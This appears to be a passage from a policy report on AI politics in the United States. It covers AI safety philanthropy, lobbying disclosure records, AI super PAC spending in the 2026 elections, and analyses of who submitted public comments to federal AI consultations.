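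Other critics, such as Williams (2026) in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argue that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. The movement's finances give this some support. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the next wave of giving at $40 billion a year and reported that it depended on two companies going public. Donors who expect to get rich from an AI company may still want strict rules for it, but they would bear part of the financial cost of those rules.

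The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its giving to all causes together was just over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

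The figures for other funders are rougher. They come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on a forum for effective altruists, and its compiler calls many of them best guesses. Some money may be counted twice because funders also give to one another.

| Funder | Who is behind it | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
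| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | A charity with a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss charity that also invests | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |

The biggest grants that Coefficient Giving describes are for research. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation working on how to make AI systems do what people intend. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to control untrustworthy models, will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI's progress, will get $68 million over three years. Coefficient Giving also funds policy work and recently hired someone to lead that work in Washington, but its totals don't show how much of the money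 goes to advocacy. It says it is spending faster because many experts now expect transformative AI within a few years.

Bloomberg's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) put AI lobbying at a record $130 million in 2025, and Coefficient Giving alone committed nearly three times as much that year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Coefficient Giving's grants pay largely for researchers and computers, sometimes over several years, while the lobbying figure excludes companies' own research spending. Federal lobbying reports at least allow a comparison between companies. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported nearly $2 million and Meta $5.99 million, according to Axios. Comparing safety charities with either company would require the charities' own lobbying reports.

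Little of this money seems likely to reach anyone who speaks for rejected job applicants. Resolution and Redwood study the behaviour of advanced models, not whether an employer's software ranks people fairly. Humanity AI, a $500 million coalition of funders with a broader interest in AI and the public, has begun with much smaller sums. Granted AI's *Humanity AI's First $18M*, a company blog post, describes grants of $500,000 to twelve organisations, each enough for two or three extra staff for two years. So even if the critics are right that donors have given some AI safety groups a great deal of money, the gap for applicants would be no smaller.

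### Safety as an argument against binding rules

Sacks accuses Anthropic of using talk of danger to get strict rules. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) make nearly the opposite charge, that AI companies use safety methods and the language around them to steer governments towards voluntary standards.

Their main example is testing models for dangerous abilities. Companies promise to add protections if a test shows that a model has reached a certain level, and they present the tests as rigorous enough to rely on. When legislators propose binding rules, the companies emphasise how young the science is. OpenAI advised the US government in 2023 to help such "nascent" tests mature. Amodei wrote of SB 1047 in 2024 that the same immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the voluntary promises look more scientific, and legislators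 can always wait for the next round of research.

Yew and Judge also describe technology that makes existing rules harder to apply. Google told the European Commission in 2021 that certain privacy techniques would prevent it from seeing the data that trained a model, so it would struggle to prove that the data met the draft AI Act's requirements or to give regulators access. In the same submission, Google asked the Commission to leave open-source software out of the Act, and the final law exempts much of it.

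Yew and Judge do not argue that the safety methods fail, and a company can sincerely believe that a test is useful but too immature to put into law. Their evidence is mostly companies' public statements, which show what the companies argued for but not whether those arguments changed a rule.

SB 53 gives some support to both charges. It is binding, and Anthropic can comply easily because it already publishes a safety policy. But the law also lets companies write the protocols they must publish. Sacks would have a stronger case if Anthropic lobbied for duties that only it could meet, and Yew and Judge would have a stronger case if Anthropic opposed every duty it could not write itself.

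### Four points in dispute

The disagreement rests on four questions that researchers can at least partly answer: who takes part, whether those who don't have effective proxies, whether taking part or spending changes the rules, and whether paying people to take part or redesigning consultations would help. For each question, the table lists a finding that would count against each view.

| Point in dispute | "The people harmed are left out" | "Scattered groups are represented anyway" | "Regulation serves the well funded" |
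|---|---|---|---|
| Who turns up | People harmed, and groups they belong to, file detailed comments as often as companies do | Nobody speaks for the people harmed, even on proposals that affect them badly | Large companies oppose strict rules more often than startups do |
| Whether the absent have effective proxies | Charities or rival companies ask for what the people harmed say they want, and stay to the end | Proxies pursue other goals, or drop out when the work becomes technical | Safety groups win rules that cost their own donors' companies money and customers |
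| Whether turning up or spending changes rules | Officials adopt requests from poor groups as often as similar requests from rich ones | Drafts move towards the biggest spenders against the views of voters and experts | New rules cost large firms a bigger share of sales than small ones, and small firms gain ground |
| Whether paid or redesigned participation would help | Governments pay people harmed to take part, and the rules come out the same | Paid participants report harms that no proxy had raised, and officials change the rule | Paid participants win protections that large companies opposed and small ones can afford |

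Attendance figures alone will not settle much, because Olson, Denzau and Munger would all expect most job applicants to stay at home and disagree only about whether their absence hurts them. Evidence that lobbying money rarely changes a rule would matter more, because it would count against both the fear that companies buy weak rules and the fear, held by Sacks and others, that they buy strict ones.

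## What American lobbying and campaign records show

In the United States, lobbyists must report what they spend to persuade officials, and political committees must report what they spend on elections. These records are the best public evidence of who has the money and staff to influence AI policy, although the forms were not designed with AI in mind.

### What a lobbying report leaves out

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbying firm files a quarterly report for each client, and an organisation with its own lobbyists files one for itself. Each report lists the lobbyists and the bodies they contacted, and gives one dollar total, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Filers choose their subjects from a fixed set, such as taxes, trade or defence. The set doesn't include AI, so filers must enter it in a free-text box under another subject.

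Organizations that report lobbying spending don't have to divide the total by subject. If a software company spends $900,000 in a quarter, mostly on a tax bill, and also mentions AI, a researcher can count all of the $900,000 as AI lobbying or none of it. The true figure, which only the company knows, is somewhere in between.

Small lobbying efforts don't appear in the records. A lobbying firm doesn't have to register for a client who pays it $3,500 or less per quarter, and an organisation doesn't have to register if its own lobbying costs $16,000 or less per quarter. An employee counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one contact with officials and spending at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying over three months, so a chief executive who visits a few senators each year usually doesn't count.

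The law also doesn't cover public relations, advertisements that urge voters to phone Congress, or grants to think tanks. Advice on how to approach the government can go undisclosed too. The defence company TurbineOne works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate on its AI messaging, but the firm has not registered to lobby for it and so does not disclose the fees, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Responses to an agency's published request for comments don't count as lobbying either, so a company can comment on every AI docket without reporting it.

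### Limits on charities

Companies may spend as much as they like on lobbying, but charities that receive tax-deductible donations must not make it a "substantial part" of their work. Because that phrase is vague, the law lets most of these charities choose a fixed scale instead. Their lobbying budget is then limited to 20 percent of their first $500,000 of yearly charitable spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of anything above that, up to a total of $1 million a year.

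Under this scale, a charity that spends $2 million a year can spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying, with at most a quarter of that going to urging the public to contact legislators. Even the largest charity on the scale can spend no more than $1 million a year on lobbying. Anthropic spent nearly twice that on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

Some groups get around the limit by setting up a sister organisation, which may lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. The Leadership Conference works this way, with a separate charity for research and education. The limits apply only to legislation, so a charity can comment on an agency's proposed rule as often as it can afford to. The restrictions therefore disadvantage charities more in Congress than in agency rulemaking.

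### Counting the lobbyists

About one in four federal lobbyists worked at least partly on AI in 2025, according to *Generative Influence* (2026), a study by Tanglis and O'Grady for the consumer group Public Citizen. They searched the reports that lobbyists filed with the House of Representatives from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles, data centres or a few related terms such as facial recognition. They took the total number of lobbyists from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics.

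| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists who mentioned AI issues | 1,332 | 3,570 |
| Share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 26% |
| Lobbyists who mentioned data centres | 68 | 406 |
| Clients | 304 | 1,024 |
| Pairs of one lobbyist and one client | 1,672 | 6,110 |

The last row counts lobbyist-client pairs because many lobbyists work for several clients. Someone who mentioned AI on behalf of five clients counts as one lobbyist but five pairs. Companies and their trade associations accounted for 5,016 pairs in 2025, or 82 percent. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and all other clients accounted for the other 1,094.

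The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business association, had the most AI lobbyists, with 91. Microsoft had 63, Meta 55, Intuit 51 and Amazon 48. Of the 100 clients with the most AI lobbyists, 91 were companies or trade associations, including all of the top 30. The thirtieth had 28 lobbyists, so no union or civil rights group had more than that.

These numbers exaggerate how many people work on AI, since one mention of AI in a year is enough for a lobbyist to be counted. Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that the lobbyists they counted work on many issues. Intuit, for example, makes tax software, so its 51 lobbyists probably spend much of their time on taxes. Some of the growth since 2022 may also come from lobbyists who now write "AI" when they describe work they were already doing.

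The search would also miss a data centre company's lobbyist who wrote only "energy infrastructure", and anyone working through the committees that advise PJM. PJM runs the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 states, and decisions made there can affect the electricity bills of people who have never heard of it. A former chairman of the federal energy regulator has a consulting firm that represents the Data Center Coalition there.

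OpenSecrets counts 774 organisations lobbying on AI, 250 fewer than the 1,024 clients Tanglis and O'Grady found. Their broader search probably explains some of the difference, because their total includes power companies that mention data centres but not AI. But they also merged subsidiaries with parent companies, which should have lowered their count.

The corporate lobbyists also don't all want the same thing. Most work for clients outside the software industry, including hospitals, drug companies, banks and film studios. The study sorts clients by type, not by what they asked for, so the 82 percent includes both AI developers and companies that want protection from them. The figure is good evidence that companies have far more lobbyists than everyone else, but it doesn't show how many of those lobbyists oppose a given rule.

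Public Citizen takes a side in this debate. It ends its study by urging Congress to write enforceable rules for AI and not to override state laws wholesale, and one of its staff had made a similar case to a House committee two months earlier. Anyone can check the study's counts against the public filings. Its claim that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation is harder to verify, since Congress often fails to pass laws on subjects that attract few lobbyists.

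### Counting the money

AI lobbying reached a record total of almost $130 million in 2025, including $37.2 million in the last three months, 38 percent more than in the same months of 2024. Bloomberg Government calculated the yearly total by adding up lobbying firms' fees on every report that contained any of a long list of keywords, such as "big data", "robotics" and "smart glasses". The true figure could be higher or lower, because the total includes fees for work that had little to do with AI and leaves out the reports that companies file for their own lobbyists.

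Most of the figures in the news come from those company reports. The table shows totals for the first two quarters of 2026, taken from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and a later Axios article.

| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | Nearly $2 million |
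| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million |

Amazon spent $4.4 million on lobbying in the first quarter, and Microsoft spent $2.69 million in the second. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta again spent the most among the large technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million.

Meta's and Microsoft's lobbying totals cover more than AI. Meta's lobbyists also worked on privacy, encryption and children's safety online, and Microsoft's worked on tax and software patents. Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals are closer to a true AI figure, because AI is nearly their whole business. Their totals are also growing much faster. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and more than four times as much a year later. Part of the rise came from its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models, which its lobbyists were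 also discussing.

Advocacy groups publish larger totals by adding companies together. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on lobbying in the first quarter. Six of the companies together had 307 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress. The total covers lobbying on all issues, not just AI, and Issue One supports stricter rules for the industry.

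OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO). This is the latest combined figure for the three companies. POGO put their spending since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026.

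POGO's figure of $7.5 million doesn't fit well with the others. POGO calls it a 23 percent rise on the previous quarter, which implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in that earlier quarter. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, gave $3.17 million for OpenAI and Anthropic in the same quarter. That would leave about $2.9 million for Nvidia, yet Stan also reported that Anthropic, with nearly $2 million, had spent more than Nvidia. The most likely explanation is that fees to outside firms were counted twice, because companies include these fees in their own reports and the firms report them again. The upward trend is clear in either version, but it would be unwise to compare a company's total in one article with a rival's in another.

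### Groups with something to lose

Musicians and record companies have a lot to lose from AI, and they lobby on a similar scale to some AI companies. Bloomberg Government reported that the Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, paid lobbyists more than Apple or Anthropic did. This comparison, like the rest of the analysis, seems to count only payments to outside lobbying firms. Anthropic spent $3.1 million on lobbying in total in 2025, so it may still have outspent ASCAP.

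Olson's theory explains the music industry's lobbying on AI fairly well. Much of the music that developers want for training belongs to a few record companies, which therefore have a concentrated interest. Songwriters are scattered, but they join ASCAP to get their royalties, and its lobbying on AI is a by-product of their membership.

Unions, civil rights groups and child-safety groups are harder to compare with AI companies because their reports, like Meta's, combine AI with other issues. A union's quarterly total also covers wages, pensions and trade, and outsiders can't tell how much of it went to AI. The best available measure is the 18 percent of lobbyist-client pairs in which the client was not a company or trade association. But that share also includes universities, which may mention AI because they want research money. The share working for people whom AI has harmed must be smaller,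 and most who do this work are proxy advocates.

State records would not fill the gap. California, where Anthropic supported SB 53, requires every organisation that employs a lobbyist to report its spending each quarter and list the bills it tried to influence. Organisations without a lobbyist must also report if they spend $5,000 or more in a quarter. A researcher can therefore find the groups that worked on SB 53, which is more useful than knowing only that they lobbied on AI. But filers don't have to say how much they spent on each bill or whether they supported or opposed it.

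### Money in the 2026 elections

Campaign records are easier to interpret than lobbying reports. A *super PAC* is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, along with the candidate each payment was meant to help or harm. But donors who want to stay anonymous can give to a nonprofit that passes the money on to the super PAC. Charities that receive tax-deductible donations may not take sides in elections.

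AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 campaign, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The count comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. White's often-quoted figure of $250 million also includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry, which was about twice that of the AI industry.

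The largest AI network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard in place of state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections. Each network has one committee for each party.

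Donations far exceeded spending on these seats. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reported more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups with undisclosed donors. The Center, which campaigns for limits on election spending, describes these gifts as an effort to elect sympathetic candidates. But it lists Anthropic among the donors, so the total may include money that Anthropic had barred from election use. Some of the rest was still unspent on election day.

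The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, where a party's voters choose its candidate. More than $20 million of that went to the Democratic primary in a Manhattan district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, was running. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First, which wanted regulation, spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Leading the Future therefore kept one critic out of Congress without gaining an obvious ally.

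After that, both networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the networks had noticed how much voters disliked AI and data centres. Denzau and Munger's model would predict something similar, since money buys less where voters are paying attention.

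The table shows the Bores race and some of the closer contests in November. Its figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Leading the Future and linked groups | Groups wanting stronger safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
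| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | — | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | — | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
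| Colorado 8th district | — | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | — | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | — | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews attacked her opponent over the industry's support, calling her "Data Center Darline". White gave a lower figure for that race, nearly $4.1 million, but by either figure the industry spent more on it than on any other close contest in November.

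The November results are weak evidence that AI money backfired or that voters preferred one side's views on AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that the money was clearly not working, but the results also follow party lines. The two sides supported six Republicans in these races, and only Ricketts won. Democrats did well across the country, and most of these Republicans might have lost even if AI companies had not been involved.

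Success rates can mislead in the other direction, by overstating a super PAC's influence. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, advertised that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats, so its overall success rate would be just as flattering. Spending on a sure winner can still make sense for an industry that wants the winner's goodwill later.

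Technology workers and unions have raised some money through their own super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, which paid for the advertising against Buckhout. It launched with $5 million, compared with more than $100 million from the industry (Constantin, *Guardrails Alliance*, 2026), and targeted candidates of both parties in competitive districts (Curi, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, 2026). Another group that favours regulation, Tomorrow Together, bought $2.5 million of advertising against the Republican senators Jon Husted and Roger Marshall (Gold, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*, 2026). Both senators lost, though Husted's opponent also had to overcome $64 million from the cryptocurrency industry. Super PACs on both sides of the AI debate were also active in state elections (Chenoweth, *AI super PACs flood money into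 state elections*, 2026).

These groups show that people worried about AI can pay for a campaign when they have a union or a profession to organise through. Five million dollars can also make a large difference in a close House race, where the industry often spent less than $1 million, but it is much less useful for frightening a whole legislature. White thinks that much of the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress came from lawmakers' fear that it would spend against them, and that its losses in November have weakened that fear. If AI money works the same way, its main effect could be on bills that legislators decide not to introduce, which don't appear in campaign records. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank, enough for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores.

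## Who answers American requests for comment

Five federal requests for comment on AI drew more than 22,000 responses between 2023 and 2025, most of them from individuals. In lobbying, by contrast, companies and trade associations make up 82 percent of the lobbyist-client pairs that mention AI. Commenting is free and can take one sentence, but officials get more use out of submissions that cite law and data, and organisations write most of those.

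| Request | Dates | Comments | Who sent them |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA, AI accountability | April to June 2023 | About 1,450 | 1,262 individuals, 186 organisations |
| Copyright Office, AI and copyright | August to December 2023 | 10,371 | 9,788 without a document attached, 583 with one |
| NTIA, open models | February to March 2024 | 326 | 241 individuals, 85 others |
| OSTP, AI Action Plan | February to March 2025 | 10,068 | About 755 organisations, the rest individuals |
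| OSTP, rules that hinder AI | September to October 2025 | Hundreds | No breakdown available |

### AI accountability, 2023

NTIA (2023) reported roughly 1,447 comments on its first request, which covered audits and other checks on AI systems. Imbue's *Where are the good policy ideas?* counts 1,262 from individuals, 76 from nonprofits, 52 from corporations, 31 from industry groups and 27 from academic groups, plus one each from a congressman and the Senate Judiciary Committee. Imbue is an AI company and had also sent NTIA a comment.

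Corporations and industry groups sent only 45 percent of the 186 comments from organisations. Nonprofits and academics were much better represented here than in lobbying, perhaps because a comment costs far less than a lobbyist's salary. Not all of them opposed industry, and Imbue noted that some of these groups exist to limit what government does.

Corporations mostly asked NTIA to let them regulate themselves, or at least to keep any rules narrow. ADP, which sells payroll and personnel software, favoured self-regulation for the time being because the field was young. Nonprofits and academics more often wanted enforceable legal standards. Scholars at Washington University in St. Louis, for example, argued that audits and certificates would not create meaningful trust without strong consumer and civil rights law behind them.

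Imbue leans towards the second camp. It would rather hold companies responsible for what they build than require audits, and it says it was the only one of the 20 companies using the phrase "risk-based" to oppose the idea. It also complains that many corporate proposals never named the harm they were meant to prevent, which may be true but also supports Imbue's own position.

For a follow-up, *The need for trust*, Imbue's staff used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about some 1,200 of the individual comments. They compared its answers with those of colleagues and crowd workers, and reworded the questions until they were fairly confident in the results. People wrote most about intellectual property and their own incomes, and three-quarters called for regulation.

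Artists make up 1.6 percent of American workers but sent 21 percent of these comments. Discrimination ranked low among the concerns, even though NTIA's notice used hiring software as an example. Imbue suggests that people may expect the Commerce Department to care about incomes and intellectual property, and adds that commenters who did not mention discrimination may still worry about it.

Only about 110 of the more than 1,000 comments, or 9 percent, described a harm to the writer personally, while two-thirds described a harm to some group. The docket was therefore mostly a record of what people feared or had heard about, and an official looking for first-hand accounts would have had to pick them out from the rest.

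### AI and copyright, 2023

The Copyright Office opened its inquiry on August 30, 2023. It asked whether developers need permission to train AI on copyrighted works, whether copyright can cover a work that AI helped make, and who is liable if a model's output infringes someone's rights. The office took initial comments until October 30 and replies until December 6, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Artificial Intelligence Study*, and has since published its views in three reports.

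Gupta and Ilin's *Using AI to Analyze the Sentiment of Public Comments* divides the 10,371 comments into 583 with readable attachments, which it calls "Expert Comments", and 9,788 others, which it calls "General Public Comments". These labels are rough, because a copyright lawyer who typed a comment into the web form would count as the general public, and an amateur who attached an essay would count as an expert.

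A language model then classified each comment as positive, neutral or negative about AI, and people reviewed the results. Of the comments without attachments, 91 percent were negative. Of those with attachments, 52 percent were negative, 35 percent neutral and 13 percent positive.

Gupta and Ilin call the second set "more meaningful" and "far more balanced", but that balance depends on who can write an attachment. In the second set, 75 percent of content creators were negative about AI, compared with 21 percent of technology companies. About 89 percent of all comments in the docket were negative, but an official who read only those with attachments would find 52 percent negative.

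Gupta and Ilin both work for Cornerstone Research, a consultancy whose economists advise on intellectual property and antitrust disputes. The firm could find clients on either side of the copyright fight, so it has no clear interest in favoring one. But one of the paper's conclusions goes further than its data support. Of 242 detailed comments on *fair use*, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission, 39 percent said it should not cover AI training. Gupta and Ilin infer widespread support for fair use, but they do not report how many of the other 61 percent supported it and how many were neutral. On whether copyright should cover AI-assisted works, about two-fifths of the comments were neutral.

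### Open models, 2024

NTIA's second request concerned AI models whose developers publish the *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run or change the model. In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson (2025) counted 326 distinct comments in response. Individuals sent 241 of them, or 74 percent. Firms sent 30, research bodies and think tanks 25, nonprofits 17, trade associations nine, and other senders four.

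Aaronson found that most people who identified themselves had a direct stake, for example as engineers, artists or teachers. Very few wrote as consumers. A third of the individuals stayed anonymous, and many of those strongly supported open models. NTIA had asked 52 questions, counting sub-questions, and most people answered only one or two. The software company Databricks was one of the few to answer them all.

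Most commenters favoured open models, but the wider public may not have agreed. Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people in which 23 percent supported releasing powerful models openly and 47 percent opposed it. The question mentioned biological weapons, which probably increased the opposition, but the gap is still a good reason not to treat the comments as a measure of public opinion.

Aaronson also looked for signs that officials had listened. Six days before the deadline, the head of NTIA said in a speech that the agency had already learned to compare the risks of open models with those of closed models and of publicly available information. Aaronson found little other evidence. NTIA's final report barely mentioned the comments, and its staff cancelled an interview they had agreed to. Officials may still have used comments without saying so, but commenters had no way to know.

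Aaronson and Moreno compare this docket with Australia's 2023 consultation on responsible AI and Colombia's 2024 consultation on a national AI roadmap.

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 326 | 510, of which 447 public | 73 |
| Individuals | 74% | 36% | 1% |
| Firms and trade associations | 12% | 30% | 25% |
| Research bodies | 8% | 15% | 58% |
| Nonprofits | 5% | 14% | 4% |

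The Colombian figures are hard to compare with the others because officials gave individuals a form that asked about their field of work, so a professor who commented privately counts under research. The form was online for just over a week, and the ministry published its final roadmap six days after closing it. The ministry said the comments had improved the text, but Aaronson and Moreno found that the ministry had kept the draft's structure and content and had not pointed out any changes.

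Australia received more comments than the United States from a population less than a tenth the size. Its officials also held 11 round tables and a virtual town hall with 345 participants. During the consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, a scheme in which the government used an automated system to unlawfully demand money from people on welfare. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made Australians more willing to take part. Nobody outside the government can check whether Robodebt's victims took part, because officials did not release the names of attendees at the live events.

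Australian officials published a response that linked public concerns to specific measures, such as a temporary group of expert advisers. They took up suggestions from the software company Salesforce, an insurance association and one anonymous individual. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive, which seems a little harsh on Australia, as their evidence is stronger for the other two.

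### The AI Action Plan, 2025

In February 2025, OSTP asked the public what the White House's AI Action Plan should include. The official collection of replies, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, has 10,068 entries. The federal office that compiled it removed duplicates and off-topic submissions, so the original total was higher. In a press release, *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House presented the volume as a sign of Americans' deep interest in AI.

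Most of the replies were short. Together they fill 18,480 pages, according to *White House OSTP AI deregulation public comment period ends* (2025), a forum post by someone who had submitted a reply. That averages less than two pages per reply, including the long submissions from companies. *AI in every home*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributes about 755 replies to companies, nonprofits, associations and governments below the federal level, and the vast majority of the rest to individuals.

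In *The People Have Spoken*, Harvard's Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) sorted the same replies in a way that makes individuals harder to pick out. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model assign each reply to one of three groups. This produced 16 replies from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "Civil Society", and they discarded 485. Carvão worked at IBM for three decades and now invests in technology startups.

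The team instructed the model to count individuals, academics, think tanks, media outlets, governments and all trade associations, whatever their industry, as "civil society". The category also included large companies outside technology, and the team named JPMorgan Chase, Boeing, Pepsi and Deloitte. This is broader than the charities and campaign groups that many readers would expect. It would include both a bank that wanted fewer rules and a customer whom the bank's software had turned down for a loan.

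The IAPP's figures suggest roughly how many "civil society" replies came from individuals. If organisations sent 755 replies, and technology companies and their investors sent 265 of those, other organisations sent about 490. That would leave about 8,800 replies from individuals, or about 95 percent of the "civil society" total. This is only an estimate, because the two counts used different methods.

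The other categories can mislead as well. "Small Tech" covers every technology company not on the list of 16, such as Workday, and venture capital firms, such as Andreessen Horowitz. The 249 replies therefore include some from very large businesses and don't show only what startups want.

Carvão and colleagues also read 45 replies closely and drew most of their study's quotations from them. Thirty-one were from technology companies, investors and business associations, three from other companies, and 11 from universities, think tanks, professional bodies and advocacy groups. None came from a private individual. Their account of what civil society wants therefore relies mainly on groups such as the Leadership Conference, although individuals sent most of the replies classed as civil society.

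Individuals do appear in a set of 463 replies that the model could not match to a second "worldview", such as support for faster development or concern about safety. These replies contained few detailed proposals. Most were hostile to AI, and the most common complaint was that developers had stolen creative work. Others warned of lost jobs, damage to the environment or threats to national security.

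The team discarded 485 replies for offering nothing constructive, not for their opinions. These included "Please bring some data centers to Utah!" and one that called AI a "huckster scam". Dropping them is reasonable in a study of policy proposals, but it does not fit well with the claim that the replies offer "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI". Respondents chose to reply, and the team then removed some of the bluntest replies.

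The study is more useful on disagreements within industry. True Ventures, an investment firm, called compulsory assessments of algorithms a "gut punch to startups", while Anthropic wanted to require developers to test powerful models for national security risks. Meta opposed export controls on open models, while Anthropic wanted strict ones. Headcounts that group all these companies as "industry" hide such differences.

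### Rules that hinder AI, 2025

OSTP took comments on its narrower question, about rules that get in the way of AI, from September 26 to October 27, 2025. The forum post counted 243 comments shortly before the deadline, and Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* (2025) reported "hundreds" a few days after. Earlier that year, OSTP had received more than 10,000 replies to a broad question. The shorter comment period and less publicity may account for part of the drop, but the new question also gave an illustrator or a rejected applicant much less to write about.

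Axios reported that industry had "fully" embraced the request for comment. The US Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Technology Association and the R Street Institute, a think tank, were among those asking the White House to override state AI laws and speed up permits for data centres. The American Hospital Association wanted federal health privacy law to override more state law. Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber, praised the administration's Action Plan and called the request critically important to business.

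Proxy advocates also replied. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, asked for independent audits of AI in hiring, housing, lending and public benefits. EPIC's *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center* argued that cutting rules would lower trust in the authorities that are supposed to protect people. Public Citizen, which says it has more than a million members and supporters, filed one comment, *Comment on OSTP’s Request for Information* (2025), which counts the same in a tally as a one-sentence comment from an individual.

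This was OSTP's third AI request of the year. In May it also collected views on a federal plan for AI research, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*. An organisation that wanted to answer all three had to do so in under nine months. The Chamber has policy staff for this, but a tenants' association or a small charity would probably have to choose which to answer.

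The public had even less to respond to when the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced AI models in August 2026. The White House had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the companies that had read it were large, while developers of open-source models had largely missed the preview. Without the text, people outside those companies could only comment on the secrecy.

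### Evidence in the longer comments

Headcounts don't show what the comments contain. Tran and colleagues measured one part of that content, the sources commenters cite. They searched the Federal Register for AI terms and kept 40 dockets, from ten agencies, that were mainly about AI and had led to some kind of government response. These dockets held 13,698 comments.

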